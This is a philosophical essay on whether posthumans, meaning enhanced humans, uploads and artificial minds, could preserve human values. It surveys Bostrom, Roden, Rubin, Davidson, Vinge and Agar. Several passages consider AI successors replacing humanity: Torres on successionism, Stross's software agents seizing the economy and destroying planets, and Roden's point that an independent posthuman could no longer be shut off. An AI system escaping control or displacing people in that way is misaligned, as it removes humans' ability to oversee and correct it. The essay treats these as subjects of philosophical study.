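# Whether posthumans could preserve human values

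## What posthumans are, and what it means to preserve a value

Posthumans are hypothetical beings that descend from humans, or that humans make, and that no longer have human capacities or live in a human way. Writers usually mean descendants with heavily altered bodies and brains, people who have moved their minds onto computers ("uploads"), and artificial minds built from scratch. Values may change along with the beings that hold them. Philosophers disagree widely about whether posthumans could preserve human values, partly because they mean different things by "posthuman" and "preserve".

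### Two definitions

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" far beyond anything a present human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory and reasoning, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music and humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with appropriate feeling to events and other people.

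A being can be posthuman in Bostrom's sense by healthspan alone, so a woman who reached 300 in excellent health, with the tastes, loyalties and politics she had at forty, would qualify. Becoming posthuman therefore need not change anyone's values. The word "appropriate" does bring a standard into Bostrom's account of emotion, but a being need not meet that standard to be posthuman. The posthuman life he describes also keeps many ordinary human concerns. At 170, his imagined posthuman listens to music that stands to Mozart as Mozart stands to bad Muzak, plays elaborate games with friends, and volunteers for an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom deliberately chose a pleasant example, and he grants that other posthuman lives could be wretched.

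In *The Disconnection Thesis*, David Roden (2013) thinks this definition is too tied to improvement, because some conceivable posthumans would have lost capacities that Bostrom prizes. His example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members have no personal agency. Roden instead defines posthumans by their independence from what he calls the Wide Human, the network of people, languages, cities, laws, machines and domestic animals in which people and the rest of the network depend on each other. Objects such as toothbrushes belong to it as much as their owners do. A posthuman is a descendant that has left this network as a result of technical change and can now function and reproduce outside it. Its own descendants are posthuman too.

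Leaving is all that Roden's definition requires. It fixes nothing about what the departed being is like inside, and so its values are an open matter: they might be ours, or they might be unrecognisable. They might not even be values in a familiar sense. Roden imagines beings that share a rich form of thinking without language and so lose beliefs and desires of the kind that a sentence can express. (He also argues that nobody can judge posthumans before they appear.)

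The two definitions pick out different beings. The 300-year-old who pays rent and buys groceries is posthuman for Bostrom but still human for Roden. A feral self-copying machine with no capacity much beyond a clever person's would be posthuman for Roden but not for Bostrom, though Roden thinks beings of low ability are unlikely to break away. Whether a posthuman could have human values is an easy question on Bostrom's definition, because the 300-year-old is a posthuman who has them. The question is harder for beings whose capacities or circumstances have changed so much that we might expect their concerns to change too, and both Bostrom and Roden take such beings seriously.

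### Descent, transformation and replacement

Roden needs a notion of descent that does not depend on birth. His "wide descendants" are the products of any technically assisted process that some part of the Wide Human, or an earlier wide descendant, started. Because the process can start with an earlier wide descendant, the chain can continue indefinitely, and a mind designed by a machine that people designed is a wide descendant of humanity. So are genetically altered children, uploads and synthetic organisms. Roden rejects the alternative of treating posthumans as a population that can no longer breed with humans, which he finds in the work of the philosopher Nicholas Agar, because uploads and machines do not breed in that way. He adds that technology influenced human descent long before anyone thought of posthumans. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured people who could digest milk as adults.

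Wide descent covers two different histories. In a transformation, people who already exist change into posthumans. In a replacement, newly made beings take their place. In October 2026, Émile Torres (2026), who opposes both routes, described a quarrel between their supporters in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. On Torres's account, most of Silicon Valley's futurists want posthumans to be extensions of themselves, whether enhanced, merged with machines, or uploaded. A rival group, the successionists, want autonomous artificial minds to inherit the world. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who favour transformation, because he has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that proposes to digitise his brain. Torres also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for writing that uploads might someday help humanity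 escape its physical limits.

Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", predicting that posthumans who ran the world would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources that humans consume. People who hope for transformation need not share this prediction, and some hold what Torres calls the "coexistence view", in which humans and posthumans live side by side. Torres finds this implausible, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The distinction between the two routes is useful even if Torres's prediction is wrong.

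Transformation and replacement differ in how values carry over. Someone who is transformed starts with the old values and can notice if they begin to change, assuming the person survives the transformation, which philosophers dispute, especially for uploads. In a replacement, values have to pass from one mind to another through design, upbringing or imitation. Altered children fall between the two cases, because they are new people but grow up among those whose values they may or may not adopt.

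The choice of route also matters for reasons other than preserving values. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) imagines someone painlessly killing all six billion humans and replacing them with very similar people. The replacements would presumably have values much like ours, but Bostrom thinks everyone should still resist the exchange because it involves six billion involuntary deaths. He objects to replacing existing people with posthumans for the same reason. In his later essay, he notes that someone could accept that it would be good to be posthuman while denying that it would be good for us to become posthuman.

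### What people value and what is good

"Human values" can mean the things people care about or the things that are good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler distinguishes the two in an interview with 3:AM, *death afterlife justice and value*. He thinks that valuing something involves a cluster of attitudes and dispositions towards it, including a belief that it is valuable. He has not tried to explain what it is for a thing to have value. The distinction matters because people can be wrong about what is valuable.

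John Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* that most societies long ranked slaves and women below property-owning men, and that the majority accepted this ranking as moral wisdom. Successors who faithfully preserved such a society's held values, meaning the values that in fact guided its members, would have preserved slavery. Danaher argues more broadly that held values go on changing even if there is an eternal moral truth, because people's awareness of that truth and their attitude to it would still change.

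Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is such a truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists think that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and this stronger realism is the kind that matters for posthumans. Anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides them into three groups. Some think that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Others think that it is meant to state a fact but never does, much as an atheist thinks about the claim that God loves us. The rest think that it can be true, but only in the way that a diamond can be worth $1,000, since the diamond's price depends on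 what people think, while its being carbon does not. If the stronger realism is right, posthumans could abandon every value that humans now hold and end up either closer to the moral truth or further from it. If anti-realism is right, there is no independent truth for them to approach, and anyone who judges their values has to do so from some set of values, whether ours, theirs or another. An anti-realist can still condemn slavery, and one in the third group can even claim to know that it is wrong.

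### Four senses of preserving human values

Friendship is a good test case because nearly everyone values it and we can easily imagine posthumans for whom it has changed. Preserving friendship could mean at least four things.

In the simplest sense, successors preserve human values if they care about the same things humans do. Uploaded minds would preserve friendship if they sought out friends, stood by them and grieved when they lost them. It is less clear how close the match has to be. Danaher notes that people can stay committed to an abstract value, such as friendship, while their conception of it changes. He also lists three ways a whole set of values can change: the range of beings that matter can widen or shrink, goods can be added or dropped, and priorities can shift. Posthumans who still valued friendship but let every other good override it would barely share the human value. Some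 people would settle for less than shared concerns. Danaher reports a suggestion by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that we want the general practice of valuing things to continue, as well as the particular things we value now. Posthumans devoted to projects that no human could understand would continue that practice, even if they had no friends.

On a second reading, a value is preserved if the valued things continue to exist, no matter who values them. Suppose that machines run the world and keep a few million humans in a comfortable reserve, where people make friends as they always have. Friendship would continue even if the machines did not care about it. The reverse could also happen, since a solitary posthuman might value friendship above everything else but have nobody to be friends with.

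People may want a valuable thing to last even if something better could replace it. Jacob Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, observes that some forms of utilitarianism seem to require people to end a loving relationship whenever this would make way for a slightly better one. Many people reject that, and one explanation, which Nebel takes from G. A. Cohen, is that caring about a value differs from caring about the thing that bears it. Someone who loves a friend cares about that friend, not about keeping the world's total of friendship high. Nebel accepts this distinction but doubts Cohen's conclusion that we have reason to preserve every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, since nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last for ever. He does find it reasonable to hope that people will keep the particular kinds of pleasure they have now, even if losing some of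 them would let people feel better overall. Someone might similarly regret the end of friendship even if posthumans had a richer kind of bond.

The first two readings take human values to be the concerns humans have now. On a third, they are what humans would value on reflection. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) defines values roughly as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. As Bostrom spells out those conditions, something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Suppose that humans in that position would come to see favouring friends over strangers as a fault, and would prefer equal warmth towards everyone. Posthumans who felt that equal warmth, and had no particular friends, would then have preserved human values in the reflective sense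 while losing something that almost every living human cherishes.

Lewis himself points to a gap in this reading when he asks who "we" are. Different people or cultures might reach different views of friendship after reflection, so there would be no single human view for successors to keep. *On the limits of idealized values*, a 2021 essay by Joe Carlsmith, raises a further doubt about whether the preferences of an idealised self have any special authority over the actual self.

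In the last, historical sense, successors preserve human values if their values descend from ours through changes that each stage could justify. A lineage is a chain in which each stage produces or becomes the next. The early members of one lineage might make friends with artificial minds and be able to explain why to their doubtful elders. Some generations later, people might be able to share memories directly and see good reason to base friendship on this instead of conversation. Later still, close friends might merge into one mind for years at a time. A present-day human might not recognise the result as friendship, but each stage could justify the change it made. If friendship instead declined because everybody was too busy, the lineage's history would be just as unbroken, but it would not have preserved friendship in this sense or, probably, in any other.

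An author who has one of these senses in mind can easily seem to contradict an author who has another. Even so, the literature contains five views that really do differ:

- The idea of posthumans with human values contradicts itself, because a being that kept our values would not be posthuman in the way that matters.
- Human values are bound up with human lives, and this is a reason to stay human.
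- Posthuman values may already be ours, in that we would want them if we understood them fully.
- Human values can continue through a chain of gradual changes, even if the two ends of the chain have little in common.
- Successors should be free to set their own values, whether or not these resemble ours.

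## The argument that the idea contradicts itself

Some critics think that a posthuman with human values is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. If they are right, no posthuman could hold human values, however carefully its makers worked, so nobody needs to ask how values change over time or how to build a mind that keeps them. Critics reach this conclusion, or something close to it, from the meaning of "posthuman", from a dilemma about what would make a posthuman future good, and from the limits of what present humans can know.

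### A contradiction by definition

The shortest argument runs as follows:

1. A posthuman is a being that has gone beyond everything distinctively human, including human values.
2. A being that has gone beyond human values no longer has them.
3. A being preserves human values only if it has them.
4. Therefore no posthuman preserves human values.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is only a decision about how to use the word "posthuman". Neither Bostrom's definition nor Roden's supports it, since Bostrom's posthumans can keep their old tastes and loyalties, and Roden's definition leaves their values open. Anyone who adopts premise 1 will need another name, such as "near-human", for a being that runs on a computer, thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and still loves its children. We would still have to ask whether near-humans could preserve human values, which is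 the question we started with.

Premise 1 would be more than a stipulation if human values belonged to a human essence, a set of properties that no human can lack. Roden considers this possibility because it would make posthumans easy to judge. We would list the essential human properties, find which ones a given posthuman had lost, and judge the loss. He compares this method to negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. If humans are essentially able to deliberate and choose, for instance, then some posthumans would not be persons, and becoming one of them would be a plain loss. Roden rejects the method because he thinks essences play no part in our best explanations of how living things came about. Biologists explain new species by variation and isolation within a population, without appealing to essences.

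Even if Roden is wrong about this, essentialism does not establish premise 1. On that view, losing any one essential property is enough to stop being human. If having a living body is essential, an upload is no longer human, but it may have kept all its values. The critic still has to show that anything that stops being human also loses its human values.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. Machines that kept a human population comfortable would preserve friendship in one ordinary sense, even if they did not care about friendship themselves.

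### The dilemma about intelligible goods

A better argument starts from what people say in favour of a posthuman future. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond present human limits, often say that posthuman life will be wonderful and also that we cannot imagine it. In notes on posthumanism for Newcastle University, David Rose accuses the liberal ones among them of trying to have their cake and eat it. If the posthuman future is desirable because it enlarges liberal values, we can imagine it quite easily. If we cannot imagine it, its supporters cannot explain why it would have value for us. In full, the dilemma is this:

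1. A posthuman future is good either in terms that present humans can understand or only in terms that they cannot.
2. If it is good in terms they can understand, it offers more of what humans already value, and so it is an enlarged human future and not a posthuman one.
3. If it is good only in terms they cannot understand, nobody can say why it would be good for us or claim that it preserves what we value.
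4. Therefore no future is both truly posthuman and one that we can describe as preserving human values.

Charles Rubin (2008) argues in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* that even familiar goods become unfamiliar once the beings who enjoy them have changed enough. Transhumanists attract people by promising health, wealth, happiness and long life, which nearly everyone wants, but these words get their meaning from ordinary human lives. Rubin mentions brain-machine interfaces, which doctors might first use to let paralysed people move and handle things, restoring health in the usual sense. As the technology improves, healthy people adopt it too, and eventually a person without it may count as disabled. Happiness changes more drastically. Rubin discusses David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, who looks forward to brains engineered for constant euphoria and supplied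 with experiences by virtual reality. Pearce also wants to remake the rest of nature so that no animal suffers. Rubin expects that people would be alarmed if an alien fleet arrived to do all this for us.

The brain implant raises the standard for health, but that standard has also risen within human history. A man who still had all his teeth at sixty was once unusually healthy and is now ordinary, and nobody concludes that we have stopped valuing health. The standard for "healthy", like the standard for "tall", depends partly on the population. Pearce's euphoria, by contrast, may change happiness itself. Many people think that real happiness includes having something to be happy about, but a brain that is euphoric whatever happens does not need that. A posthuman society could keep using the word "happiness" after losing much of what we care about under that name.

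A value could also survive the loss of the word for it. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and thoughts. Even if they obey, he cannot tell whether their outlook has changed, because the new phrases may play the same role as the old ones. So posthumans who never spoke of friendship might still have it. Rubin is right that the survival of a word does not show that the value has survived. We would therefore have to look at each value separately, and some might turn out to have survived.

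Premise 2 is the weakest part of the dilemma because it assumes that a future that is good in human terms is a human future. A population of uploads might copy themselves, live for millions of years, and refuse to lie to each other because they think lying wrongs the one deceived. We would understand their honesty. Calling them enlarged humans because of it would again make alien values part of the definition of "posthuman".

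The dilemma also treats understanding as all or nothing. A six-year-old knows that married people like living together but does not understand much else about why adults value marriage. Posthuman lives might likewise be good in ways that we only partly understand, and Bostrom's suggestion that some posthuman values may already be ours depends on this possibility. Rubin does not think that transhumanists can maintain this position. He quotes Bostrom's statements that preserving personal identity is not everything and that transhumanists want to explore kinds of value now closed to us. Rubin argues that once someone accepts both statements, "worthwhile" may come to mean worthwhile by a standard that no human can apply, and support for the posthuman future becomes a matter of faith. He thinks this faith compares badly with biblical faith, which also has an unknowable end but involves pursuing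 it through acts that people understand, such as self-discipline.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who recommends a future *because* of goods that no human can comprehend. It does not apply to someone who recommends it for longer lives and better medicine and accepts that unfamiliar goods may come with them. It also does not show that human values would be lost. Parents who cannot follow their daughter's mathematics cannot say what is valuable about her proofs, but they may still have taught her to love truth.

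### Where a value comes from and what it applies to

Rubin has a deeper reason for thinking that human values depend on the conditions of human life. He starts from a distinction in Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* between being human and being humane. The *FAQ* recommends cultivating humane qualities, such as compassion, curiosity, a sense of humour and the wish to be a better person, in preference to preserving human nature as it stands. Rubin replies that these qualities are good only because of the kind of being we are. Compassion matters because we can suffer and have separate bodies and no shared mind. We admire the wish to be better because improvement is hard, and we have to struggle against our own passions instead of buying an upgrade. If transhumanists remove these conditions, Rubin writes, "all bets about the resulting moral universe are off".

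Rubin may well be right about where these values came from, but a value's origin does not determine what it can apply to. Compassion probably began with the care of helpless young, and people now feel it for octopuses, whose line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Similarly, people developed arithmetic to keep track of grain and livestock, but it works for anything that can be counted. Some values do have a narrow range. Giving up a seat on the bus is kind only among beings who get tired of standing, so uploads would have no use for the custom.

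In Rubin's account, compassion is good because beings suffer and are separate from each other. If so, it has a point wherever separate beings suffer, whatever they are made of. It would lose its point inside a hive mind whose parts felt everything together, or among Pearce's euphoric descendants if they could no longer suffer. Even then, the hive or the descendants could have reason to feel compassion for outsiders who still suffered. The wish to be better would still have a point for any being that found improvement difficult. A posthuman who could buy patience might stop admiring it, but still struggle to improve in some other way that could not be bought.

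James Hughes, another transhumanist whom Rubin discusses, imagines people choosing their moral dispositions from a menu that includes benevolence, Islamic law and the selfishness Ayn Rand recommended. Rubin asks where the disposition to choose one over the others would come from. Someone who switches on benevolence must already care about something that benevolence serves. That concern might be a human one that the technology left unchanged, or an earlier switch might have produced it. Rubin thinks the example shows how confused the promised freedom is. It also shows that a being able to edit its values needs some values to guide the editing, and nothing prevents these from being human ones.

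### Roden's impasse

Roden does not argue that posthumans cannot have human values. He argues that we may be unable to assess them and yet have a duty to do so, and he calls this the "posthuman impasse". It has the following steps:

1. Descendants of present humans could become posthuman through technical change, and what people do now may contribute to this.
2. People who may help to create such beings have a duty to assess the outcome, so that they can favour good outcomes or at least avoid bad ones.
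3. Some possible posthumans would be so unlike us that we could not assess their lives.
4. It would be irresponsible to ignore those posthumans.
5. Therefore we may have a duty that we can neither carry out nor set aside.

In an earlier statement of the impasse, in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) wrote that transhumanists seem morally obliged to "evaluate the unevaluable". If nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, that duty would be contradictory, but this would not make the idea of posthumans with human values contradictory. In his later statement, Roden claims only that assessment may be impossible, and he describes the duty as one that other considerations can outweigh.

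Premise 1 is a modest claim. Evolution has already produced new forms of life, including us, and Roden sees no reason to think such novelty has ended. For premise 4, he cites Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which people lose control of the economy to software agents. The agents trade too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up, and they grind inhabited planets into more "productive" material. If our technology might lead to something like this, we need to consider it in our plans. But Roden notes that Stross, as the author, can decide that his future is dreadful, while people who met real posthumans would have to judge for themselves.

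The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Roden takes first from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, which would then create still greater intelligence at increasing speed. He compared the event to the rise of humankind. Roden extends the comparison, suggesting that we might understand such beings no better than a rat understands justice, number theory or public transport. Vinge also wrote that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

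Vinge's reason for this remark is narrower than the remark itself. He thinks the classical frame assumes isolated and unchanging minds that communicate through slow channels such as speech. Superhuman minds might copy parts of themselves, merge, and separate again. If one of them deceives another and the two merge the next day, it is hard to say who has wronged whom. Vinge then says that some ethical notions would still apply. His examples are a rule he attributes to the statistician I. J. Good, that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us, and perhaps a way of telling self from others by how much information flows between them. He adds that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost". Vinge expected the framework of ethics to change and much of what we value to survive, so his remark is weak support for the claim that posthumans could not be judged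 at all.

Roden also takes from Vinge the speculation that posthumans might have experiences but no sense of being someone who has them. He supports this with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that our sense of self depends on having sense organs and limbs that belong to a single body. A swarm of mobile units might be conscious without a sense of self. Many ethical theories rely on whether a being can suffer, or whether it can form and pursue its own idea of a good life. If a swarm could not experience itself as having a life that might go well or badly, those theories would hardly apply to it.

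The most detailed case is Roden's own example of minds that think without language. He begins with Davidson's argument that to have beliefs, you must understand that a belief can be mistaken. You can understand this only by comparing your beliefs with other people's, and for that you need a shared language. If Davidson is right, believing that Lima is in Peru depends on public language, and so does wanting to visit it. Roden then supposes that people replace language with a medium that serves the same purposes better. He takes the idea from the computer scientist Brian MacLennan, who described systems of continuous images in which every slight variation could carry meaning. Unlike written marks, which each have to be one letter or another, these images would shade into each other without limit. One image could represent a way of transforming other images, so people could use the medium to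 reflect on their thoughts, as we do with sentences. Their descendants might then have no beliefs or desires of the familiar kind.

Roden admits that the example relies on disputed views about language and the mind, but it still raises a difficulty for anyone who asks whether such beings would preserve friendship. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. Beings without beliefs could not value friendship in that sense, even if they spent most of their time in close company. We would have to either widen the account of valuing or conclude that these beings had lost our values along with our way of thinking. Both options leave open whether posthumans who still use language would keep our values.

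### Whether an outlook could be wholly alien

Davidson's work also provides the main objection to the idea of posthumans entirely beyond our understanding. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues against the view that different cultures or periods may organise the world through "conceptual schemes" so different that nobody can translate one into another. Davidson pointed out that people who claim this usually go on to explain the strange scheme in ordinary English.

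Davidson asks what would entitle us to call something an outlook if we could not translate any of it. The usual answer is that an outlook fits the world, or fits experience. Davidson argues that a set of sentences that fitted all possible experience would simply be true. A wholly alien outlook would therefore have to be largely true but impossible to translate, and he doubts that we understand this description. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we translate it and say that it is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we have no idea what would make the sentences of an alien outlook true.

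He supports this with an account of how we understand each other. You and a friend are watching a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can do this only because you assume he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat in front of you. We have to assume even more agreement to interpret a single sentence of a completely unknown language. Davidson calls this assumption charity, and he thinks that nobody can interpret anyone without it.

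By this argument, we can recognise posthumans as having an outlook only if we share a great deal with them, and otherwise we have no grounds for saying that they have an outlook that differs from ours. Davidson considers a reply based on a case much like a posthuman lineage. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English, and that the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small differences would then have added up to a total one. Davidson asks how we could know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. We would have only our understanding of what they told us, and we might start to suspect that we had misunderstood the Saturnians.

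Davidson's answer works better for planets than for a lineage. Each generation learns from the one before, so a historian halfway along might understand the beings at both ends. We at the beginning could not check what the historian told us, so Davidson is right about what we could know, but it does not follow that the beings at the far end have no outlook.

Davidson's argument makes it hard to describe posthumans as alien in every respect, but a further limit is that it does not guarantee they would keep any particular human value. The agreement it requires is mostly in belief, and most of it concerns everyday matters such as boats and weather. Posthumans could share all of these beliefs and still care nothing for friendship.

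In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden replies that Davidson shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that *we* could interpret them. He develops the point in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, mainly against the philosopher Robert Brandom, who ties thought to the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Philosophers who explain minds by saying that some interpreter could make sense of them must say who that interpreter is. If they mean an ordinary human, then whether a being has a mind depends on how clever humans happen to be. If they mean an ideal interpreter, they have not said what it can do, and it might need to be posthuman itself. This seems to answer Davidson's objection as far as possibility is concerned, since a posthuman could have an outlook that other posthumans understood but no present human could recognise.

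In his essay on disconnection, Roden denied that we had any grounds for believing in posthumans that humans could never understand, because a permanent limit of that kind would require a human essence. He has since allowed, in a passage that appears in Synthetic Zero's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), that some possible posthumans might be "radical aliens", which nobody could effectively interpret. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, he gives one argument for them, based on "hyperplastic" agents that can alter any detail of their own structure at will. A hyperplastic that disliked the memories it associated with milk could find the relevant connections and remove them. Davidson held that no strict laws connect physical states with beliefs and desires. If so, a hyperplastic could not work out which beliefs or desires it would have after rewiring itself,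 and rough rules from its past would stop applying as its structure changed. It would have to plan in some other terms, and we could not understand it by asking what it believed or wanted.

This argument is weaker than Roden's reply about interpreters. The absence of strict laws does not rule out reliable ones, and an agent that wanted to predict itself could leave large parts of its structure unchanged. Roden's own example also begins with a hyperplastic that dislikes something, a kind of description he thinks would be useless. He later concedes, in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. Still, a being that rewrote itself so freely would be unlikely to preserve human values or any others.

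### Judging posthumans by making them

In his essay on disconnection, Roden proposes a way out of the impasse. He expects the morally important features of posthumans to be "diachronically emergent", which means that nobody could work them out from the starting conditions before the process had run its course. People could then study the result and predict similar cases. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens, such as people able to think both in sentences and in MacLennan's images. Roden concludes that if we have a duty to assess posthumans, we have an interest in creating them or becoming posthuman ourselves. He prefers becoming posthuman, because those who change may be able to influence what posthuman life is like.

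An assessment may come too late to be useful. Roden bases the duty to assess on our chance of bringing about good outcomes and avoiding bad ones. But if we must create posthumans to assess them, the assessment can't help us decide whether to create them, just as nobody can decide whether to have a child by having one first. Roden's definition makes the problem worse, because his posthumans no longer depend on the human network. Anything we could stop by cutting off its power or supplies has not yet left that network, so by the time there was a posthuman to assess, we would have lost the easiest way of acting on a bad result.

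Roden expects critics to appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something that might cause great harm. He answers that a very strict version would forbid almost every decision about technology, including a decision to give it up, because the long-term effects are always uncertain. A moderate version would require some evidence of harm before we held back, and this evidence would not exist until the technology was nearly ready. Nobody in the nineteenth century, for example, could have predicted the effects of computing from Frege's and Boole's work on logic. Roden adds that precaution is justified only if we know the worst case, which he thinks we cannot.

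But Roden himself says that some posthuman futures could bring the rapid extinction of humanity, "or something even worse", and that seems to be all we need to know to justify being careful. A moderate principle could also depend on whether we can undo a step instead of whether the step will do harm. We can often tell that a step is irreversible without knowing whether it is harmful. Biologists who know little about what a new organism will do still know that they can destroy it in a sealed laboratory and may be unable to recall it from a river. A rule against taking irreversible steps that nobody has assessed would allow most research but forbid deliberately creating an independent posthuman to find out whether it was good.

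Roden is more convincing when he doubts that we will recognise the decisive step in time. The reviewer of his 2014 book *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares it to crossing a bridge and realising it only when we look back from the other side. Vinge thought that even a general fear of superhuman machines would not stop people from building them, because a country that banned them would only ensure that someone else got them first. Rubin replies to such reasoning that restraint can be difficult without being impossible. He points out that Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known enthusiasts for accelerating technology, joined the critic Bill Joy in opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. If Vinge is right, we may have to judge posthumans after they exist, whether we want to or not. That would be a misfortune to prepare for, and it gives us no reason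 to create them sooner.

It is also unclear who should judge. Human witnesses would still have human values but might not understand what they saw. People who became posthuman would understand the life from inside, but the change might have altered the values they judged it by. If someone who has given up friendship reports that life is better without it, we can suspect that the change caused that judgment. Roden came to see the central difficulty as our inability to deliberate about becoming posthuman without prejudging the result, since the change would also determine who deliberates and by what standards.

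His earlier suggestion that we might become "just a little posthuman" is more promising. A few people could try a modest alteration that doctors knew how to reverse, while others stayed as they were, and the two groups could compare their experiences. Roden's account doesn't rule this out, since he allows that disconnection may happen by degrees. We would learn less about drastic changes this way, however, because on his view the important features of a new kind of life may appear only once it exists. Present humans therefore cannot know in advance whether very different successors would keep human values. This limit on foresight supports practical arguments for caution, including Agar's argument for staying human. But the successors might still keep those values, and that would be a contradiction only if we had defined "posthuman" to make it one.

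## The view that human values are a reason to stay human

Nicholas Agar accepts that posthumans might live well by their own standards but denies that this gives us a reason to become or create them. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Bronstein (2010), reviewing the book, remarks that few humans would enjoy the chimpanzee pastimes of grooming each other for lice and fishing for ants with a stick. Neither species is mistaken in its preferences. Agar thinks we have no evidence that posthumans would care for our relationships or our art any more than we care for ants.

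Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar endorses moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. Agar's markers for the human range include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. A gene therapy that let anyone run like an Olympic sprinter would be moderate, while one that let them run like a cheetah would be radical.

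### The argument step by step

John Danaher's *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs Agar's reasoning as follows:

1. Humans should pursue activities and policies that promote or honour their values, and should not pursue those that do not.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may produce beings outside the human species.
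4. Therefore it may produce beings whose lives and experiences have no value for humans.
5. Therefore humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Danaher added premise 1 himself because Agar needs something like it. Even with that premise, the argument moves from a claim about what *may* happen (step 4) to an outright ban on radical enhancement (step 5). Agar justifies this move with the precautionary principle and leaves the burden of proof with those who defend radical enhancement. Danaher, following the philosopher Neil Manson, replies that such a principle is only a template. Its user has to specify what counts as damage, how much evidence of damage is enough, and what we should do about it. If the mere possibility of loss were enough, Agar would face Roden's objection that such a strict principle also rules out giving up a technology.

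To reach step 5, Agar also has to show that posthumans would make us lose something we value, not just that posthuman goods have no value for us. A bat's enjoyment of echolocation may have no value for us, but that is no reason to wish there were no bats. Someone who became posthuman might give up human goods for goods that mean nothing to them now. If posthumans replaced us, human goods might disappear altogether. But if posthumans lived alongside us, we would lose nothing unless they harmed us. Agar thinks they might, and Bronstein reports his worry that people with many more years to lose would have good reasons to perform medical experiments on those with fewer. This worry is serious, but it is about power, since powerful beings can exploit weaker ones even when both value the same things.

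Premise 3 relies on a biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. Agar expects radical enhancement to create reproductive barriers. Blackford doubts it, because the barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological and may be no greater than those that class and culture already create. He also shows that the species boundary adds little to the argument. Agar's main fears about greatly extended life are that people would become more afraid of death, care less about their present loved ones and causes, and perhaps cease to be the same persons. All of this could happen to people who still had children with unenhanced people and so remained human by Agar's definition. Conversely, a small change to the chromosomes might stop a group of people from having children with anyone else without changing what they cared about. Species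 membership is therefore a poor measure of how far a change would take people from their present concerns, which is what matters.

### Whether being human obliges anyone to stay human

Even if our values come from our humanity, they might still favour changing it. Blackford points out that human standards of good and bad need not include leaving human nature as it is. People in many societies have resented ageing and wished to be stronger and cleverer. Agar agrees that these are real human desires, but objects that satisfying them may promote some human values at the expense of others. That may be true, but then we have to weigh one human value against another. If a woman wants both to live for 500 years and to stay close to her children, knowing that both wishes are human doesn't help her choose between them.

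The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, adds that we already judge some parts of human nature to be bad. We therefore seem to have a standard of goodness "somewhat independent of our concept of human nature". Buchanan sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do so without endangering the good ones. Violent aggression is an obvious candidate for such a change.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human nature is good as a whole or in some way sacred. It is less effective against Agar, because Buchanan does not say where the independent standard comes from, and it could be a human one. A man can hate his temper because of values he learned in the same household where he learned the temper. Someone who condemns aggression has a reason to want gentler humans, but that alone is not a reason to want beings with quite different concerns. Agar could also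 accept Buchanan's proviso about the good parts, since he doubts that radical enhancement could meet it.

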